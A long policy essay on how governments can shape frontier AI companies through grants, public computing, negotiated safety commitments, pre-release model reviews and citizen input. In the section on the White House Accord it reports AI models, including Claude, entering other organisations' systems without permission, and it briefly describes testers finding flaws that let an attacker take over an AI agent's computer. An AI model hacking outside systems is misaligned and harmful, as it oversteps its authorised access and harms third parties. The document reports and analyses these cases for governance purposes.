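The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion for grants to chip manufacturers. Applicants submitted financial forecasts, construction plans and hiring plans. If the department liked a project, it signed a non-binding memorandum with the company and then checked the company's figures. The department could keep bargaining until it signed a contract. In April 2024 it offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion for factories in Texas, but the company scaled back its plans and the final award was about $4.7 billion.

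The law itself barred recipients from substantially expanding chip production in China and certain other countries for ten years, except for some older types of chip. The department added more conditions in 2023. A company that asked for over $150 million had to plan childcare for its workers and, if the project did much better than forecast, share part of its cash flow with the government, up to 75 percent of the grant. The sharing requirement discouraged companies from submitting pessimistic forecasts to get more money.

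The department paid in instalments as a project reached milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production. This is the easiest kind of condition to enforce, because the government can keep the money if a company falls behind.

Getting money back is harder. The department could demand the whole grant back if a company broke the rule on expanding abroad. The law also required it to recover a growing part of the grant if a project missed its completion date. But the department could waive that penalty for delays outside the company's control, and a company could dispute a demand for repayment in court.

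### Whether recipients keep their promises

There is little evidence yet on whether companies complied with the CHIPS conditions. The department signed most of the large contracts between November 2024 and January 2025, so few deadlines came due before the terms began to change. In August 2025 the Trump administration dropped several of Intel's conditions when it converted the company's grants into shares. A new administration may therefore drop a ten-year condition early if it wants something else from the company.

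Older subsidies offer better evidence. In 2017 Wisconsin promised the electronics maker Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits for a factory with 13,000 workers. Foxconn built far less, and the state had paid none of the credits by 2021, when the two sides agreed on a much smaller deal. Tying the credits to milestones protected that money, but state and local authorities had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes for the site.

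Meeting a condition also does not prove that the money changed anything. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues (2019) studied British grants that required companies in poorer regions to create or protect jobs. They estimated the grants' effects using changes in EU rules that made some areas eligible and others ineligible. The grants raised employment at small companies, but large ones took the money without expanding. Frontier AI companies are very large, so a government could easily pay them for safety work they already planned to do.

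### Reaching companies while they are small

Sovereign AI, Britain's £500 million fund, invests in early-stage companies. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that its first deals were stakes in three start-ups and agreements to give six others computing power. The fund says a typical investment is £1 million to £10 million but does not disclose individual amounts.

A start-up can also get up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the maximum allocation would be worth about $2 million. The fund has offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories, and plans a larger programme of up to $215 million, according to the International Trade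 Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

These sums are too small to influence OpenAI or Google, but they can affect which British companies survive. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* lists AI governance and safety among the fund's areas of focus, so the fund could help create independent testing companies. Separately, it could require every recipient to test its models.

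The law firm Travers Smith notes in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* that the fund picks companies itself, while the state-owned British Business Bank usually invests through other funds. Officials therefore have more influence over who gets the money, but they face more lobbying and more blame for failures. Voters can see the fund's priorities, but they cannot easily judge whether its spending matches them without knowing the size of each investment.

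China has used public venture capital on a much larger scale. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71 percent got the government money first, a finding cited by the Congressional Research Service. They used investment records to compare the companies that government and private funds had chosen, and measured performance by the software the companies produced.

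Government funds invested across more of the country and in companies with weaker records. Those companies then produced more software, and private funds often invested after the government did. This suggests that public money can draw private investors' attention to companies they had overlooked. But the funds did not choose companies at random, so some might have grown anyway. The 71 percent figure also leaves out every company that took government money and never attracted a private investor.

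The Congressional Research Service adds that these investments often give the Chinese government a say in companies' decisions. A British or American fund could ask for similar rights in a start-up's first contract, when the founders most need the money. If the start-up later became a frontier company, the government would already have those rights. But most start-ups never become one, and later investors might insist that the government give up its rights before they invest.

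### What a frontier company might want

An established frontier company has less need for public money, but it may need land, electricity or scientific data that the government controls. The US Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for possible data centres in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round, according to the Wilson Center. The government has picked a company to negotiate a lease at one of the four, on the Savannah River in South Carolina. None of the federal infrastructure plans had produced a finished data centre by late August 2026.

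A lease could require the tenant to protect its models' weights from theft or to admit outside evaluators. The government's bargaining power would be greatest before construction, because the company could still lose the site. Once the data centre was running, evicting the tenant would also hurt its customers, probably including government agencies, so the threat of eviction would be less believable. A lease with a schedule of fines would work better than one whose only penalty was eviction.

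The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI and government data to speed up science, also gives the government something to offer AI companies. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 companies that signed memoranda of understanding to support the programme. Such memoranda usually create no binding duties.

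The Energy Department has since announced 278 research awards worth up to $5 billion. Skinner, who writes for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that 157 companies take part but that companies lead only 19 of the projects. Safety obligations would be better placed in the contracts for these awards than in the memoranda, because the department could withhold payment.

### Public computing in the United States

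The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the federal National Science Foundation (NSF), gives American researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and AI models. Its pilot began in January 2024 and was due to end two years later, but it is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators.

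In September 2026 NSF announced $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with a partner in Texas. The money pays for coordination, a website, training and support. Most of the computing comes from federal agencies and companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who wants to study a frontier company's models may therefore depend on resources donated by that company.

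NSF and the centre decide how the programme develops, with advice from a user forum. Congress controls NSF's budget but has not yet established NAIRR in law. A House committee has passed a bill that would do so, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The House version would fund NAIRR through donations from agencies and industry, with no new federal appropriation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. NAIRR would then have firmer legal standing but still depend on its donors.

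NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $655 million for AI, about a third less than the $965 million in its 2025 plan, but also supports making NAIRR permanent.

California has a more democratic plan, but the project has no computers yet. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud, preferably belonging to the University of California. A 14-member group would design it. The state's secretary of government operations would appoint eight members from universities, laboratories and the technology field. Legislative leaders would choose the other six, three from labour organisations and three from ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups.

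The group would dissolve after reporting to the legislature, so these members would help design CalCompute but not run it. Under the text the California Legislature passed, none of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. The university may also accept private donations. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, is still seeking the legislature's funding, although the report is due on January 1, 2027.

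### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. Start-ups, other companies, universities and public authorities would have access. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

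Industry will lead the gigafactories, so they are only partly public. National authorities and the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, can jointly buy computing time from a chosen gigafactory, according to a summary by the Council of the European Union. This gives them a reserved supply of computing, some of which they could set aside for safety research. It also gives them some influence as a large customer, but not an owner's control over what other customers train there.

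The EU's call for AI gigafactories set an application deadline of November 12, 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* expects decisions around the start of 2027 and the first operations within 18 months of signing. EuroHPC manages the evaluation. The Council, made up of national ministers, adopted the regulation behind the gigafactories, and the European Parliament gave only an opinion. Parliament, which is directly elected, therefore had less say over these rules than over most EU laws, which need its approval.

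### Switzerland's public model

In Switzerland, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained an AI model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. According to Swisscom (2025), the centre contributed over 10 million GPU hours, and funding came from the ETH Board, which oversees the universities, and from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom itself.

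The developers published the model's weights, its code and information about its training data, and anyone may use or change the model. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), the long-term aim is to provide an open alternative to commercial models.

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus has passed four million downloads and that its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles sensitive papers in many languages. A local company adapted the smaller version of the model for the canton, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

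Apertus is still weak at programming, mathematics and tasks with many steps. One engineer estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it in client projects, mainly because its answers too often go beyond the sources it is given.

Researchers and university managers decided what to build. The Swiss government appoints the ETH Board and parliament approves its funding, but neither citizens nor legislators vote on what goes into Apertus. The model uses a large share of the country's public computing power, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this. Publishing the allocation process and giving other researchers a hearing would at least make that choice easier to follow.

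### How small these budgets are

The Congressional Research Service reports that the largest American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that AI investment in the United States is likely to approach $600 billion in 2026. At the 2026 rate, private investors would spend about $68 million an hour. The table shows how long they would take to spend as much as each public budget. The figure for Apertus covers only computing, at an assumed $2 per GPU hour.

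| Public programme | Public money | Time for US private investment to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, computing only | About $20 million | 18 minutes |
| NAIRR's operations centre | $35 million over five years | 31 minutes |
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | $675 million | 10 hours |
| All NSF spending on AI | $655 million requested for 2027 | 10 hours |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | About a week |

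The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because companies also use their data centres to serve customers, while a public programme can devote most of its computing to research. But the gap is too large for this to matter much. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts the capacity of the American NAIRR pilot at about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to SATW's *Compliant by design*, Apertus needed more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for several months, so one project of that size could take up most of the pilot's capacity.

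### What a smaller public model can influence

Researchers can use public computing to test AI models independently. With a model whose weights are public, they can repeat a company's safety experiments and check whether a safeguard still works after someone modifies the model. NAIRR's aims include research on security and on how models reach their answers. But public computing does not give researchers access to a company's unreleased models, and tests on weaker models will miss any danger that appears only in the most capable ones.

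A public model can also serve as a fallback. If a company raised its prices, changed its terms or cut off service, Ticino could keep translating documents with Apertus. This makes it easier for a public agency to refuse a bad contract, but only for tasks the public model does well. For example, the Pentagon could not have replaced Claude with a translation model in 2026. Agencies can also download stronger models from private companies, so a public model's main advantages are that agencies know how it was made and can influence its next version.

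Publishing a model's methods may have the widest effect. A government programme in Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it could see exactly which data the Swiss team had used. A public developer that documents its data and respects copyright also makes it harder for private companies to tell regulators that doing so is impossible. Companies can still argue that these practices make models worse, and the head of the Singapore programme agrees that openness rules out some useful data. But regulators would have a real example from which to estimate how much worse.

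Publicly funded and publicly owned AI gives a government little influence over what a frontier company builds next. Customers who want the best programming assistant will not switch to a public model that is two years behind, so the company loses little by ignoring that model. To compete for those customers, a public laboratory would have to spend about as much as the private ones every year.

### Is a public option worth the money?

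Supporters of public AI argue that a few companies should not control a technology that everyone depends on. The UC CalCompute Coalition notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market. A public developer can serve languages with few speakers, train students and study problems that offer no profit. It can also be more open about its choices than a company with trade secrets to protect. Bruce Schneier prefers public AI to government shares in AI companies.

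Critics can point to the two-year gap and argue that a government could get better results by buying or downloading an existing model. They can also argue that public developers repeat work companies have already done, and that politicians keep paying for a weak model out of national pride. Apertus lends these criticisms some support, since its developers say it was never meant to rival ChatGPT. But its computing cost perhaps $20 million, a modest price for a translation tool, a research project and training for engineers. The criticism would be much more serious if Switzerland spent billions trying to catch up.

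Public AI may also subsidise the companies whose power it is supposed to reduce. Apertus runs on Nvidia chips, and NAIRR introduces young researchers to its donors' products. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. In the United States, NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to open models for science that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is developing.

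This objection holds for chips, where governments have few other suppliers. It is less convincing for models, because an open model can reduce its users' dependence on OpenAI or Google even if it runs on Nvidia's hardware. Governments can limit the problem by writing software that runs on several makers' chips and by publishing what each donor provides and gets in return.

The evidence supports modest public provision over an attempt to match the frontier companies. Shared computers for researchers cost little, and outside scientists need them to check companies' claims. A public frontier model would make sense only if several countries shared the cost, or if private companies refused to supply governments on acceptable terms.

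### The release case

A federal grant could require the company to wait for independent evaluators whenever its safety staff object to a release. This condition works best while the government still owes the company money. If a month's delay would cost about $196 million, as in the procurement example, an unpaid instalment of $500 million would give the company a good reason to wait. If the government has already paid, it can only demand the money back after the release, and a court may take years to decide.

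No government is known to have a grant like this with a frontier company. If one did, the officials in charge could also waive the condition, as the Commerce Department waived conditions for Intel, because they wanted the model themselves. A law could require them to publish any waiver before the release. Voters would then have up to three weeks to object, and legislators could question the officials before the model was in use.

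A government could not delay the release by funding or owning AI itself. Researchers using public computers could access the model beforehand only if the company let them, although they could help find its faults later. Agencies that distrusted the model could use a publicly owned one for simple tasks.

A public laboratory could face the same decision about its own model. If it published the weights, as the Apertus team does, it could never recall them. Its head might be as eager to release as any chief executive, and safety staff at a university have no more power to stop a release than their counterparts at a company unless someone gives it to them. A legislature that funds a public model could make funding conditional on an outside safety review before each release, without having to bargain with a private company.

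## Negotiated commitments and government access before release

A government can ask a company for commitments even if it owns no shares in the company and has no grant to withhold. In 2026 the Trump administration asked the largest American AI companies to let officials test new models before release, to hire outside auditors and to have their boards oversee safety. The companies agreed, and Congress did not vote on any of these arrangements.

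### Why companies agree

A company may sign a voluntary commitment to reassure its customers, but it also wants things that officials control. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government can offer more work of this kind, or a role in writing future rules. It can also threaten to exclude a company, restrict its exports or back a stricter law. Officials don't have to make the threat openly if the company has seen a rival treated this way.

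AI companies make vague promises under hardly any pressure. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles for "human-centred" AI in December 2026. A British foundation drafted the principles after King Charles III, who has no power over AI policy, invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

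### What makes a promise binding

Outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they can read the promise and tell whether the company has kept it. They can check whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date, but they can't prove that it failed to "take safety seriously".

An auditor helps most when the company does not control what the auditor sees and publishes. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who therefore have a reason not to upset them. Financial auditors have the same problem, but a public board inspects the work of those who audit listed American companies, while no equivalent body inspects the work of AI auditors.

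Consumer-protection law can turn a public promise into a legal duty. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It usually cannot fine a company for the first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

In 2012 the Obama administration wanted the FTC to use this power to enforce privacy codes that companies, civil society groups and experts would write together, as the think tank Brookings recounts. It expected this approach to be faster and more flexible than ordinary rulemaking, but Congress never passed the law the administration proposed.

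The FTC would be poorly suited to enforcing promises made to the White House. It would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss commissioners who bring an unwelcome case. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act offers another route. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A company can weaken its framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

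### Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's technical access began with voluntary agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and continued the testing. The center can report a problem to the company but cannot stop a release.

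In September 2025, OpenAI said that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that an attacker could have combined them to take over the computer the agent was using. The company fixed them within one business day. The center had received early access but found the flaws in the released product, so good cooperation did not ensure that testers found everything before release.

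### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aim of working "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems. The arrangement was voluntary, because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself require a private company to hand over a model.

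Anthropic was then limiting its Mythos model to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies. On the same day, it said it was adding another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with broad input.

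### Pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI

Later that month the government acted without a voluntary agreement by putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and lifted the controls at the end of June. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) contrasts this treatment of Anthropic with the White House's stated commitment to deregulation.

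The legal basis is uncertain. Export controls on commercial technology usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. A company with millions of online users cannot easily check everyone's citizenship, which may explain how a limit on exports could also remove a product from the American market.

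If the government did rely on this Act, Anthropic could reasonably have objected that the department had previously advised that letting foreigners use software on American servers was not in itself an export. But the Act exempts these decisions from ordinary public comment and court review procedures, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than fixing the models.

In late June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 because the administration asked it to, then went ahead after further work with officials. The government needed no legal authority to ask, and it issued no order that anyone could challenge or that officials had to lift.

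Anthropic's models may have posed a greater danger, which would have been a good reason to treat the two companies differently. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, while OpenAI was discussing an offer of shares to the government. Without published criteria, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the different treatment was due to the models or to the companies' relationships with the government.

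### The framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave officials until August 1 to finish a framework for reviewing models, and they met the deadline. On August 4 they briefed the leading companies, which had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor. The companies agreed to the arrangement, which the administration did not plan to publish.

Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and present national security risks. Her source said officials had not clearly defined either of those conditions. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count and allows the process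 for measuring them to be classified.

Officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready to launch, which is too late to affect most development choices. During the review, however, the company would keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. This would restrict internal use of the model before release, a use that many AI oversight proposals overlook.

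The framework appears to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and a company can't recall after release. Some developers of these models dislike the exemption because customers might prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed.

### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy makes tests work better. If companies know the exact questions, they can train a model to pass without making it safer. Criminals and foreign governments could also learn from published results which attacks a model can carry out, or which safeguards fail. A company may share more about its weaknesses if its rivals will not read about them.

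These reasons justify hiding test questions and some results, but not who reviews a model, how long the review takes, what level of danger triggers it or how a company can object. Twenty-eight organisations led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish this kind of information, while accepting that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen.

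The groups warned that priority access gives the government power to deny a model to the public. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had called the secrecy "baffling" in August, according to Fortune.

Publishing the rules would also help the administration. If it had stated in advance which capabilities lead to a delay, it could have shown that it held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard.

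### The White House Accord

The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Trump posted it online the same day. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI; the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

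webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
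3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The concern about hacking came from recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that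 hears directly from safety staff could help in such a case.

None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model, and the auditor checks the controls the company has chosen for itself. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) is more favourable in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the document in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

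The administration announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Government testers had already found flaws that OpenAI had missed, so complexity is a weak reason to take the companies at their word, though it is a good reason to draw on their knowledge.

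Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump adviser David Sacks disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Emil Michael, who had negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the task force's vice-chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

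| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can hold back a model |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can examine, when the work must end and who can read the results |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
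| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The dates make the Accord more binding, because journalists can ask each company in January for its auditor's name. But a company could meet the December deadlines by hiring a friendly firm and giving it little to examine. The board commitment has the weakest wording, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

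### How companies kept the promises of 2023

President Biden had obtained similar commitments in 2023. Fifteen companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report their models' limits. Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, so the public could not confirm, two years later, that most of the companies had kept that promise. They may still have kept it, because companies have good reasons to say little about security.

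The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside auditor and a board committee. But if the auditors' findings stay private, the public will be in much the same position in 2028 as it was under the 2023 commitments.

### Speed, favouritism and the missing vote

Negotiation was faster than legislation. Officials wrote the review framework in 60 days, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI and that consensus remained elusive. The administration could revise the framework within weeks if a new danger appeared. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

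Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He would be right if companies that declined a review could expect export controls, and since June they have had reason to fear them. The government would then be using a power Congress never voted to give it, with no published criteria and no appeal. If companies can refuse without consequences, the framework is more legitimate but will not work on the least careful company, which has the most reason to refuse.

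Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency where the public can see and question it. Such a statute could keep the quick technical access and add criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also apply to companies that were not invited to the White House.

### The release case

The company plans to release its model in three weeks, so officials could test it for at most 21 of the framework's 30 days. They might find the danger themselves, but the framework's reported terms don't require the company to share its safety staff's advice with them. The company could also decline the review or ignore the result.

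A phone call from an official could do more. The chief executive knows that the government took a rival's models off the market in June, so a request to wait would probably succeed the same day. The official could also use the call to favour an ally, as could happen with a golden share under the president's personal control. Voters might learn of the call from a newspaper or not at all, and could respond only at the next election or by pressing Congress for a law.

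The Accord would give the safety staff's objections a better chance of reaching the board. Its independent committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem, but the chief executive could argue that an extra filter was enough and keep the release date. The auditor might confirm that the company's monitoring worked perfectly, because it detected the danger, yet have no say in what the company did next.

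The company could go further and promise not to release a model over its safety staff's written objection until the auditor has reported to the committee and published a summary. If it put this promise in the safety framework that California requires, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking it. The maximum penalty is $1 million, while a month's delay might cost $196 million, so the company might still release the model and pay. But the attorney general would have to bring the case in open court, where voters could learn that the safety staff had objected.

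## How citizens could direct the government's votes, purchases and grants

Voters elect some of the officials who vote the government's shares, write its contracts and award its grants, but they have almost no say in those decisions. Several methods could give citizens more direct influence, though most don't require anyone to act on the result.

| Method | Who takes part | What they produce | Who has to act on it |
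|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who hears about it and has time to reply | Written comments | Usually nobody, though US agencies must consider comments on binding rules |
| Representative poll | A sample that resembles the population | Percentages for and against | Nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | Fifty to several hundred people chosen by lot, who study a subject together for several days | Recommendations | Usually nobody, unless the organiser has promised a response |
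| Online deliberation | Hundreds or thousands of people, invited or self-selected | Statements ranked by how many people agree | Nobody, unless the organiser has promised a response |
| Pass-through voting | People with money in an investment fund | Instructions for voting the fund's shares | The fund |

### Consultations and polls

The easiest way for a government to seek citizens' views is to publish a question and wait for comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three such consultations on AI. In early 2024, the US government asked about AI models with openly available weights and received 326 comments, about one for every million Americans. Colombia received 73 comments on a national AI plan. Australia received 510 on responsible AI in 2023, and also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables.

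Specialists found it easiest to reply. The American notice contained nine main questions and 52 smaller ones. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the comments. Colombia accepted comments for nine days and published its final plan six days later. The ministry said citizens had improved the plan, but the final version had much the same structure and content as the draft.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive". That seems harsh on Australia, which published a report linking some comments to its decision to set up a temporary expert group, although its ministers were free to choose which comments to act on. An agency that consulted the public about an AI contract would have the same freedom, and would probably hear mostly from companies that wanted the contract.

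Polls reach people who would not answer a consultation. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, just as Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Half read that Sanders had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and the other half read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 48 percent with his name and 59 percent without it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

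These figures probably overstate how many people have a settled opinion. The question had no "don't know" option, and only about a fifth to a quarter of each group supported the proposal strongly. When the same poll asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent chose the option of saying they did not know enough. The question about shares also did not mention that political appointees would cast the fund's votes, or that existing shareholders would lose half their ownership.

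Support may also depend on who is proposing public ownership. After the Intel deal in August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll of 600 people in which 71 percent agreed with government stakes in American companies. Republicans were slightly more favourable than Democrats to such stakes, but much less favourable to the Sanders proposal. Congress can use polls like these to judge whether a public fund would be popular, but they are little help to the fund's managers in deciding how to cast a particular vote.

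### Passing the votes to individuals

Pass-through voting lets people who invest in a fund tell it how to vote their portion of its shares. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 29 percent of the votes at a typical large American company, according to *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales 2026). All three now let some individual investors choose from a short list of voting policies rather than decide on each proposal. The manager votes the shares of everyone who does not choose.

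Very few people use the option to choose a voting policy. When Vanguard offered it to individual investors, 2 percent made a choice, and 40 percent of those handed the decision back to Vanguard, so only about 1.2 percent moved their votes to another policy. If a public fund held half of an AI company's votes and citizens responded at the same rate, they would direct 0.6 percent of the company's votes, and officials would control the fund's remaining 49.4 percent.

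Hart and colleagues attribute the low response to "rational apathy". An investor with shares in 500 companies would need many hours to study the proposals, and one person's vote almost never changes the result. The managers also decide which policies appear on the list. A government that ran a public fund could likewise offer citizens only policies that suited it.

### AI agents that stand in for citizens

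*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI to solve low turnout. A model would learn an investor's preferences and vote on their behalf. Eventually it might predict how the investor would vote after studying a proposal properly.

Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a similar idea for AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). They had 746 Americans divide budgets among AI safety priorities using three methods. Each participant discussed one budget with four AI agents, gave a short interview so that an agent could speak for them on a second, and shared their views on a third with a single AI that wrote the plan alone. On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent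 spoke for them and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the plan.

Many people therefore found agents an acceptable substitute. But nobody in the study discussed a budget with other humans, so the results cannot show whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine comparing the two.

The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. An agent moved the group's budget closer to its client's wishes if the client told it to write more or cooperate less. Claude agents had the most influence and Mistral agents the least. A citizen who knew this could therefore gain more influence than a neighbour who felt just as strongly. A vote about an AI company would also involve a conflict of interest if that company's model represented the voters.

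### Anthropic's public constitution

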